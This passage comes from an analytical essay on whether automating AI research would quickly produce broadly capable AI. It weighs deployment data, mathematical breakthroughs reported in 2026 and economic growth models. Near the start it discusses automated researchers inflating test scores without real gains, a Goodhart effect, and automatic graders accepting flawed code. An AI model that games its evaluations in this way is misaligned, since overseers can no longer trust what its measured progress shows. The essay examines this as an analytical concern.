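In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) gives a reason why the pass-through might fall. He expects automated researchers in an isolated data centre to raise their systems' test scores without making the systems much better at the work the tests represent. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

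1. AI systems become good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their systems would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example does not help, because for most tasks the relevant examples do not exist.
4. Simulations and artificial data cannot fill the gap.
5. Broad ability therefore has to wait until people and firms use AI throughout the economy.

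Reed warns that his claims are bombastic and says the one about missing data is partly a guess. He accepts that superintelligence is possible but doubts that it would quickly follow from automated AI research.

As evidence that skill needs practice, he points to how uneven AI's abilities are. Models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while still losing at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. It says an engineer spends a week on each environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. If general skill came easily, AI companies would have little reason to buy environments that each correct one failure.

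One reply is that general learning methods make much of this practice unnecessary. In the past, training on internet text improved many skills together, so practice at one task can help with others. Reed answers that reinforcement learning had shown no convincing transfer of this kind after more than a year of heavy use. But even if every job requires some practice, the amount can vary greatly. A tax lawyer moving into competition law has much to learn, but far less than a school-leaver does.

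The claim about missing data depends on the difference between a description of a task and a record of someone doing it. The internet has vast numbers of complete computer programs, but for most other jobs it has mainly commentary and advice. A model trained on such text may write well about strategy in the card game Dominion and still play badly. The argument is convincing for negotiation or management, but less so for accountancy and insurance, where firms keep years of ledgers and claims. AI companies could pay for access to those records without first deploying AI across the economy, although the records often leave out why someone made a decision.

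### Learning from fewer examples

Most tasks have at least some relevant examples to learn from. A new manager, for instance, starts with some reading and experience of other jobs, makes mistakes for a few months, and often becomes competent. If a task had no relevant examples, an AI system would learn nothing about it, even if it could learn a thousand times as much from each example.

Human learning also suggests that much better AI learning methods are possible. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that a person's learning takes about 10^24 calculations. If training the first AI system to match top human experts took 10^29, that would be 100,000 times as many. This compares the number of calculations rather than the number of examples learned from.

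Automated researchers might not find them soon. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with new model designs. They warn that this could produce only a temporary speed-up, because the parts that AI cannot improve would soon account for most of the computing. Patel and Han's finding that better data contributed more than new methods also supports Reed's view.

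However, Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress on narrow tasks could make AI better at other work. A system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use.

### Simulation and learning during use

Simulation works well for games, whose rules are known. Reed sees two obstacles to using it for most other work. One is that automated researchers could not reliably tell whether their systems were improving. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. If automatic grading is that unreliable in programming, a field AI companies know well, it is likely to be worse in fields they know less about.

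The other obstacle, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information about what people want does not exist until they make choices in a market, so no simulation can contain it. Founders also cannot know for certain what customers will buy, but some guess better than others and correct their mistakes sooner. AI systems could likewise outperform people even if both need feedback from the market.

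How long the need for deployment would delay broad ability therefore depends on how quickly a system can learn on the job. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could design a good method for such learning, because they would have no varied set of real problems to test it on. They could partly make up for this by withholding data they already have. For instance, they could train a system without one programming language or one branch of law, then measure how quickly it learned the missing subject with each method. A method that did well on this test might still fail in work where success is hard to score.

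If such a method worked widely, a company could put thousands of copies of an AI into different workplaces and pool what they learned. Broad ability would still depend on deployment, as Reed argues, but developing it might take months instead of decades. About a billion people already use chatbots every week, but most of these conversations include no record of whether the advice worked, so they provide less practice than one might expect from their number.

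### The mathematics of 2026

Reed published his argument in May 2026, just before AI began to solve many famous mathematical problems. That month OpenAI shared a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in geometry. The company found it while testing an unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. The company used roughly 10,000 agents and said the cost was in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

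On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing results on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success, including the failures, was about $1,100 to $11,000.

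OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented three more discoveries on 26 October. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. Another disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logical problems are for computers. The third concerned the mathematical foundations of particle physics.

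On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a solution around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### General ability or easy checking

Several details suggest that AI's general reasoning improved. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October results covered most areas of mathematics and that almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt. Most were general proofs, which usually need an argument that covers every case. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Alpöge supplied the initial strategy for the work on the Riemann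 hypothesis, but he says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every logical step. The proof was about 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read carefully. By the next day, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had run four computer checks on the whole proof and found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A developer can use such checks to select good attempts and train the next model. As in AI research, a developer can also tolerate many failures, which here occurred on 91% of the problems.

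Results in theoretical physics are harder to check than those in mathematics and computer science. When OpenAI published its October results, a computer had already verified the ones in mathematics and computer science, but physicists were still reviewing the one in particle physics, according to 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews. November's results also included a candidate theory of quantum gravity, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). A computer can check whether such a theory is mathematically consistent, but only experiments can show whether it describes nature.

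In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued that OpenAI's system could be either a real step towards general AI or a clever combination of the proof assistant Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics. He argued that OpenAI had disclosed too little to settle the question, noting that outsiders did not know how it had trained the model or what part Lean had played.

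Both explanations are probably partly right. Skill at mathematical reasoning now transfers between distant areas of mathematics, which is evidence against the idea that engineers must fix every weakness separately. The autumn's results don't show that it transfers to work without a clear test of success. In November, the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own office tasks still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

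The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. If so, the autumn's events are strong evidence that AI can improve at the narrow skills that drive the research loop, but much weaker evidence about the broad skills Reed had in mind.

### What the results have changed in practice

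The proofs transformed mathematics but have had little practical effect so far. One of the October results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues rate its practical value as "none". It provides a guarantee for some methods of testing whether a number is prime, but programmers already use fast tests that are almost never wrong. The full Riemann hypothesis does not change this.

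The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is an even clearer case. Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis to show that particular problems had no fast solution. The disproof provides a method that is faster than trying every possibility on large enough problems, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that such a problem would need at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a problem that large. Other researchers may yet make the idea useful.

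The Navier–Stokes equations describe blood flow and the weather, and engineers and forecasters already solve them approximately on computers. A proof about the equations' exact solutions does not by itself improve those calculations.

OpenAI lists cryptography among the fields that its ten August results advanced, but a theoretical advance in cryptography does not necessarily weaken any code in use.

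Narrow progress could still affect computer security sooner than most fields, because an attack on a code or a program is software and can be used once it works, without building a factory or running a clinical trial. In Project Glasswing, a single Anthropic model was already finding software flaws faster than people could patch them. Narrow progress can therefore have serious effects outside the laboratory well before AI becomes good at most jobs.

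### Why laboratories respond more slowly

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how much AI can speed up different fields. In the model, the speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how severely the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

Suppose AI could do 90% of the tasks in AI research but only 30% of those in drug development. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero, even infinitely productive AI would make AI research at most ten times as fast and drug development at most 1.4 times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limits rise to 100 times and about 2 times. The same improvement in AI would therefore speed up AI research more than drug development.

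Benjamin Jones uses cancer drugs as an example. Researchers identify a harmful mutation, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, and look for a compound that blocks it without serious side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, now do much of one step. These systems do not make cells grow or patients recover sooner, but better predictions could save years by reducing the number of failed trials.

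### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

Faster chip-making could relieve the shortage of computing power that may limit automated research, but it depends on physical work. In a paper for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or, with robots' help, build and run more chip factories.

They expect the loops to start in that order. The software loop alone could cause a software intelligence explosion. They call an explosion that also needs better chips an AI-technology explosion, and one that needs more factories as well a full-stack explosion. The table gives their estimates for each loop on its own. They call these estimates very rough, and the estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

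| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

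Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute had recently been growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, they estimate, software has room for about twelve years of progress, chip technology for six and chip production for five. The software estimate is especially uncertain. They assume that five tenfold gains would bring AI's learning up to human efficiency and that seven more are possible. They expect current approaches to chip technology to yield only a hundredfold gain. The remaining gains in chip technology would require chips close to a physical limit on how little energy a calculation can use.

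Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip design later than AI research, even though chip designers work mainly at computers. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside specialised companies, so AI developers do not have it. The tasks are also more varied, and many ideas need physical tests. Reed expects progress to be slow under these conditions. Manufacturing adds further delay. From the growth rate of AI chip sales, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the industry would need about a year to make as many new chips as already existed.

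Building more factories also requires mining, construction and transport, which in turn require capable robots. Robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance. A robot has to handle objects it has never seen, and its mistakes can break equipment or hurt people. Practice in simulation helps because the laws of motion are known, but materials bend and wear in ways that are hard to model.

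Once robots could do all of this work, acceleration would be more likely than in software. Doubling the number of robots would double the number they could build, so even a small improvement in their design would accelerate growth. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 90% when all three loops operate together, compared with 75% for software and chip technology.

In one scenario they find fairly plausible, a software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows down, after which further progress depends on better chips and new factories. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting systems find ways to shorten the industrial delays. Which scenario occurs depends partly on whether AI that excels at writing software also becomes good at engineering.

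Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold increase in effective compute with a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a trillionfold increase would produce four such jumps. This assumes that ability keeps rising with effective compute as it has in the past. If more effective compute improves broad capabilities less than it used to, AI could make four such jumps in mathematics and programming but improve far less in engineering, medicine and management.

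## Whether research or ordinary work would add more to growth

If AI becomes good at most jobs, including research, it could raise economic output by speeding up discovery or by doing more of the ordinary work that employers already pay people to do. In an article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett argued that ordinary work would contribute more at every stage, even after AI could do everything researchers do. They relied on growth accounting, which divides an economy's past growth among its causes.

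### Research in past growth

Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by about 1.9% a year. Roughly half of this came from capital deepening, meaning each worker had more machines, buildings and software. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, contributed about 0.8 percentage points. New technology raises it, but so do better management, practice on the job and the spread of known methods between firms.

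Erdil and Barnett credited research with about 0.4 of those 0.8 points a year, a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points a year to research funded by private firms. Public money pays for only about a quarter of US research, but Erdil and Barnett cited a study suggesting that publicly funded research benefits the wider economy more and adds about as much to growth.

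They also compared how strongly output responds to each input. A 1% rise in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, an elasticity of 0.6. They put the elasticity for research at about 0.12. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, which leaves far more paid work for AI to take over outside research.

If AI made research contribute ten times as much to growth, research would add about 4 percentage points a year instead of 0.4. If AI instead did as much ordinary work as the whole present workforce, effective labour would double, and output would see a one-time rise of about 52% (a factor of 2^0.6). The extra 3.6 points a year from research would take about 12 years to add that much.

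But labour could keep adding to growth after the boost from research had faded. If the AI workforce doubled again the next year, total labour would go from twice today's level to three times, and output would rise by another 28%. If research effort rose tenfold and stayed there, growth would jump and then fall back as ideas became harder to find. At an elasticity of 0.12, output would end up about 1.3 times what it would otherwise have been.

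Because of the 20-to-1 ratio, AI labour would add more to output in research while it is scarce. Enough AI workers to match all of today's research labour would increase labour by 5% and output by 3% if they did ordinary work. If they did research instead, they would double the research workforce, which would eventually raise output by about 9%. On these figures, research remains the better use of AI until research labour has quadrupled, which takes AI labour equal to about 15% of all labour today. After that, about five of every six additional AI workers would add more in ordinary jobs.

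The assumptions in this calculation favour research. It includes the eventual gain from a discovery but not the delay before firms use it, and it assumes that laboratories and equipment expand along with the number of researchers. Still, Erdil and Barnett's figures support their conclusion only once AI labour is plentiful.

### Testing the accounting

The estimate that research contributes 0.4 points may be too low, because firms copy one another's discoveries and these spillovers are hard to measure. Erdil and Barnett considered the extreme case in which research causes all growth in total factor productivity. They calculated a research elasticity of about 0.3 from estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who made that assumption. This is still only half the figure for labour. Erdil and Barnett called the assumption unsupported, since productivity differs between countries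 and periods for many other reasons. If it were true, though, a tenfold rise in research's contribution would add 8 points a year, and research labour would have to grow tenfold before ordinary work became the better use of AI.

The accounting also treats capital deepening as separate from research, although much of it depends on new technology. A firm with enough old machines gains little from buying more of them. In standard growth theory, higher productivity also raises investment, because a richer economy saves more. With a labour elasticity of 0.6, each point of productivity growth eventually adds 1/0.6, or about 1.7 points, to growth in output per worker. Research's 0.4 points would then account for about 0.7 of the 1.9 points, or a third instead of a fifth.

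Charles Jones, whose 1995 model underlies most forecasts of the software feedback loop, studied automation's role in past growth with Christopher Tonetti. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how US productivity would have changed if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and workers improved as they actually did. In the main estimate, total factor productivity would not have grown between 1950 and 2023.

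This suggests that the spread of automation matters a great deal, but it does not make invention less important. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches a task from people to machines when the costs are equal, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve at least five percentage points a year faster than people do. It therefore depends on both how many tasks are automated and how much invention improves the machines. The evidence is weak, since Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, freezing automation would have removed at least 45% of productivity growth.

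Past averages may also be a poor guide to an economy with automated researchers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of economic models, discusses evidence that the average ability of researchers fell as the profession grew. A company could avoid this decline by running many copies of its best system. The usual estimate of the returns to research effort (the counterpart of r) for the economy as a whole is about 1/3, but allowing for the decline in average ability raises it to about 3/5.

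The labour figure has a similar weakness, because an elasticity of 0.6 applies only to small changes in labour. If the number of workers doubled and the number of machines stayed the same, workers would often have to wait for a machine. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If that held for the whole economy, doubling labour without adding capital would raise output by 48%, and even unlimited labour would raise it only about 8.5-fold. Ordinary automation therefore also needs years of investment in factories and equipment to reach its full effect.

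### What firms earn and what society gains

A firm that uses an AI bookkeeper saves a salary and will pay almost that much for the system. A firm that uses AI to discover a new material profits only until competitors copy or improve on it, while customers and other industries may benefit for decades. Erdil and Barnett point out that the firm doing the research captures little of its value, which gives AI companies a reason to sell systems for office work. This is good evidence about where the revenue will come from but weaker evidence about which use benefits society more, because firms do too little research when they capture little of its value.

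Faster research could even reduce the reward for inventing. In some models that Trammell and Korinek review, an inventor earns profits only until someone makes a better product. If automated research made inventions obsolete within months, firms might stop funding research, and growth might not speed up. AI companies' research on their own systems is a partial exception, because they can use an improvement before competitors learn of it.

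Economic output also doesn't capture every benefit. A cure for a common cancer could be worth far more to patients than it would add to measured output.

### What the models assume

Past growth cannot show what happens when machines do most of the work, so economists have modeled it. Jones and Tonetti extend their historical estimates into the future. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy that investment in computing power gradually automates. Potlogea and Ho (2025) interpret its results in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Trammell and Korinek consider automated production and automated research separately before combining them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects several research fields with the rest of the economy.

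| Model | Key assumption | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks that only people can do hold back the rest, and automation continues much as in the past | Output per person is 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060 |
| *GATE* | More computing power automates more tasks, with no effect on research outside AI | Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks |
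| Trammell and Korinek, production only | Machines replace people in all production, including the making of machines | Long-run growth becomes more than ten times as fast, even with limited land |
| Trammell and Korinek, research only | Machines replace people in research alone, with returns of about 1/3 | Long-run growth becomes 1.5 times as fast, after a temporary burst |
| Davidson and colleagues | Tasks do not hold one another back, and output pays for more compute | Growth becomes explosive when AI has automated 13% of tasks in every sector |

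The results range from a barely noticeable change to an unprecedented one, mostly because the models differ in how quickly AI automates tasks and how much the remaining human tasks limit output.

### Slow acceleration through weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks in an economy weak links, because a shortage of one limits what the others can achieve. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

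(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At their preferred value of 0.5, the exponent is 1. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by 50%. Spread over ten years, that would add about four percentage points to annual growth. This result depends heavily on σ, since output would rise by only 14% if σ is 0.25 but would reach 3.4 times its original level if σ is 0.75.

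In the full simulation, AI automates both production and research, and growth accelerates for at least 75 years. But output per person stays close to its old trend for the first twenty years, whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep 3% of them.

The simulation favours research more than the headline numbers suggest. When Jones and Tonetti add a one-time, permanent 25% increase in research productivity, output per person after twenty years is 22% above trend instead of 4%. Most of the gain comes from the boost to research, even in the most cautious of these models. A 25% boost is also much smaller than a tenfold acceleration, although it applies to research in every field, not just AI.

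Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as very preliminary and expect its numbers to change. They also start by assuming that automation continues at its past pace. If AI instead learned most office work within a few years, as some forecasters expect, that pace would be a poor guide to the next decade.

### GATE's much faster growth

In *GATE*, investment in chips and better AI automates more tasks, which enlarges the economy and funds further investment. The simulation's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.5. Weak links limit output in both models, but automation comes far sooner in GATE.

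A rough calculation shows how much the effect of automation on annual growth depends on its speed. Suppose AI can do 30% of tasks in unlimited amounts, and people move to the other 70%. At GATE's default elasticity, effective labour rises about 2.5-fold, which raises output by about 72% if the labour elasticity of output is 0.6. The economy grows by about 20% a year if this happens over three years, but the same automation adds less than three percentage points a year if it takes twenty.

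In Potlogea and Ho's simulation, AI must automate about 50–70% of tasks for growth to exceed 30% a year, their strict definition of "explosive". In a more cautious version, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, developers ignore benefits to others, and workers never move to new tasks. Growth still reaches 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, which is comparable to the fastest growth in twentieth-century East Asia.

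Potlogea and Ho don't trust the model's dates. The default simulation has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, half of what all the world's workers earn in a year. They suggest AI companies may capture only a small part of the benefits, but allowing for this barely changed the figure. Either investors are missing an enormous opportunity, or the model is wrong in a way they can see.

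GATE is the closest of these models to a test of ordinary work alone, because it leaves out AI's effect on research in fields other than AI, such as medicine and energy. Its developers say this could make the growth figures too low. But GATE also leaves out regulation, the time firms take to adopt new systems, and the difficulty of building robots for manual work, which could make the growth figures too high.

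### Automating production or research alone

Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth more reliably than fully automating research. If machines can do everything workers do, they can build more machines, and the slow growth of the human population no longer limits the economy. Even with no further inventions, output can grow as fast as machines can build copies of themselves. If machines also improve, growth speeds up.

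Limited land and other natural resources would slow this process, but most of the gain would remain. If technology improved by 1% a year and natural resources accounted for 5% of output, the economy would grow by 20% a year in the long run, compared with about 1.5% when human labour is the main limit.

If machines replace people only in research, discoveries still raise output, and higher output funds more automated researchers. But with returns to research of about 1/3, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the research workforce can grow, so this feedback cannot sustain itself and lasting growth still depends on population growth. If the population grows by 1% a year, automated research raises long-run growth from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

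The temporary burst could be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. During the burst, automated researchers might also invent the machines that automate the rest of the economy. The effect of automating research would then be permanent, because full automation of production would arrive sooner.

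The result for production has a serious limitation in the near term because it requires robots that can do all manual work. AI research doesn't require such robots, so it could start adding to growth first, even though it is the weaker source of growth in the long run.

### Explosive growth that takes decades to show

In the model by Davidson and colleagues, progress in one field speeds progress in others. Better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers, who improve both software and chips, and higher output pays for more of each. Growth becomes explosive when the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Roughly, this means each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

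*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the model, calculates that growth becomes explosive when AI has automated 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, long-run growth has already doubled. Automating a task in computer hardware research does about ten times as much to make growth explosive as automating one in the production of final goods.

The 13% threshold is low partly because, in the model, plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. If the shortage of human work limited output instead, each additional AI worker would contribute less, and growth could trail off. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

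Crossing the threshold doesn't mean that growth will soon look unusual. Jones and Tonetti give a simple formula for the time until output would become infinite:

time = 1 / ((Φ − 1) · g)

Φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback, which must exceed 1, and g is the initial growth rate. In the simulation, Φ is 1.4, well above the threshold, but g is 1.4% a year, so the process takes about 178 years.

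The same formula shows why software matters so much for the near term. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, its continuous growth rate is about 110% a year. With the same feedback strength of 1.4, it would reach the mathematical limit in about 2.3 years. A loop through software could therefore transform AI before an equally strong loop through the whole economy had much effect on growth statistics. As with Ord's curves, nothing would become infinite, but the calculation shows which loop would take effect first.

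Automating research and ordinary work together can also speed up economic growth. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, output becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation ignores bottlenecks, and they offer it as an illustration.

It may also be too optimistic about how many researchers can work at once. Trammell (2026) objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models let research go as fast as anyone likes, given enough researchers. He argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test one change before they can plan the next.

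Better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise this limit. If they improve as quickly as the research workforce grows, the standard results hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may take longer or not happen, although research could still settle at a faster steady pace. Trammell expects automated research to bring a technological explosion anyway, but says hardly anyone has studied how quickly these tools improve.

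### How ordinary use pays for research

AI research needs chips, and the money for them comes mostly from customers or from investors who expect customers later. A company that sells an AI bookkeeper can use the revenue to run more experiments and train a better system, which more firms will buy. In growth accounting, the bookkeeping would count as ordinary work, even though revenue from it paid for the research.

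Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. If spending on compute and data keeps pace with output, their condition amounts to

S + a + b > 1

S is the strength of the software feedback loop. When training compute and data both rise by 1%, output rises by a%. When research compute rises by 1%, the better algorithms that result eventually raise output by b%.

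Their estimate of AI's current effect on research is 9% per point of capability, against a threshold of 15%, which implies that S is about 0.6. Software alone would then fall short by 0.4, but revenue could make up the difference. "Output" in this condition can mean the revenue of a single company. If a company's revenue rose by more than 4% whenever it had 10% more compute and data, its progress could keep accelerating. For the world economy, a and b are probably much smaller today, because AI still accounts for only a small part of the world's income.

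Cunningham and colleagues think such effects are obviously already happening inside companies, and that they could speed up AI long before economic growth changes. But although one company can buy more chips without raising their price much, the price would rise if every company tried to expand at once, and the loop could then run only as fast as factories produce new chips.

Spending on chips cannot grow faster than the economy for long either. US spending on computers and other information-processing equipment was about $0.5 trillion in 2024, in an economy of $29 trillion, according to figures that Trammell and Korinek cite. If the economy did not grow and that spending doubled every year, it would exceed all US output in less than six years. A software explosion could avoid this limit, but research that needs ever more chips would eventually depend on AI making the rest of the economy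 larger.

In the short run, however, customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and each chip that serves customers earns enough in a year to buy one more. If the company splits its chips equally, it has 50,000 for research at first and about 169,000 after three years. If it gives 80% to research, it has 80,000 at first and about 138,000 after three years. The second split still provides more research chips after two years but fewer after three, unless investors pay for additional chips.

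## How rapid acceleration compares with AI's other effects on society

To outweigh the ordinary use of AI, faster AI research must have larger effects than the ones economists can already measure. These are still small for total employment and productivity, but they look larger for young people seeking a first office job.

### Jobs and pay

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's data to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms until June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

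Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people in exposed occupations therefore hold about 19% fewer jobs than if they had kept pace with their peers in other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no similar gap. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing people, and the decline occurred mainly where AI replaces human work rather than assisting it.

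Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and don't claim that AI caused them. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT's release, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so expensive credit alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other researchers are divided. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) also found a link only for younger workers and expected little effect on total unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not the cause, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. That is good evidence of a general slump in hiring, but such a slump would not by itself explain why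 exposed occupations fell behind the rest. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews studies on both sides, including one in which firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of juniors relative to seniors. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment.

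The evidence on pay also conflicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the asset manager Apollo, estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no effect on employment. Reduced hiring of beginners cannot explain the difference, since employing fewer low-paid people should raise an occupation's average wage. Even if Edlich and Slok are right, the loss they calculate is $28 billion a year, about 0.1% of US output. That is roughly $4,800 for each of the 5.8 million workers affected, and it falls most heavily on the lowest earners.

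Announced layoffs are the most recent indicator and the least reliable. US employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. That is fewer than one US job in a thousand. The monthly count is volatile, rising from roughly 1,300 in October to 20,992 in November. Employers also choose which reason to give, and some of the cuts are planned over years. The November figure is still worth watching because consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, now cite AI. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

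### Productivity, investment and prices

Most executives see no effect of AI on their firms' productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, mainly between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on sales per employee. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

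The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. US executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75 percentage points a year, which is two-fifths of the average growth in US labour productivity since the late 1980s. That would be a respectable gain for one technology, but far below the growth in the more dramatic economic models. The survey predates most of 2026's improvements in AI agents, so the forecasts may be too low.

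Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, help explain why wide use has produced so little. They surveyed 734 executives and found firms mostly buying subscriptions, with little of the investment in new equipment that accompanied earlier technologies. They also describe a productivity paradox like those of past technologies, and think it probably reflects a delay before the gains appear in revenue.

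So far, building AI has had a more visible effect on the US economy than using it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US output in early 2026, double its earlier share. The increase of 0.7% of output is nearly as large as the total gain executives expect from using AI over three years, although imported equipment does not add to US output. Data centres also compete with phone and computer makers for memory chips, so building them can raise prices for people who never use AI.

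Consumers gain from AI in ways that output statistics mostly omit. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the cost of electricity, computing or batteries ever fell. Many people pay nothing. If each of about a billion weekly chatbot users got $10 a month more in value than they paid, the benefit would be $120 billion a year. The $10 is a guess for illustration, but even a tenth of it would amount to $12 billion a year.

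### Harms already on record

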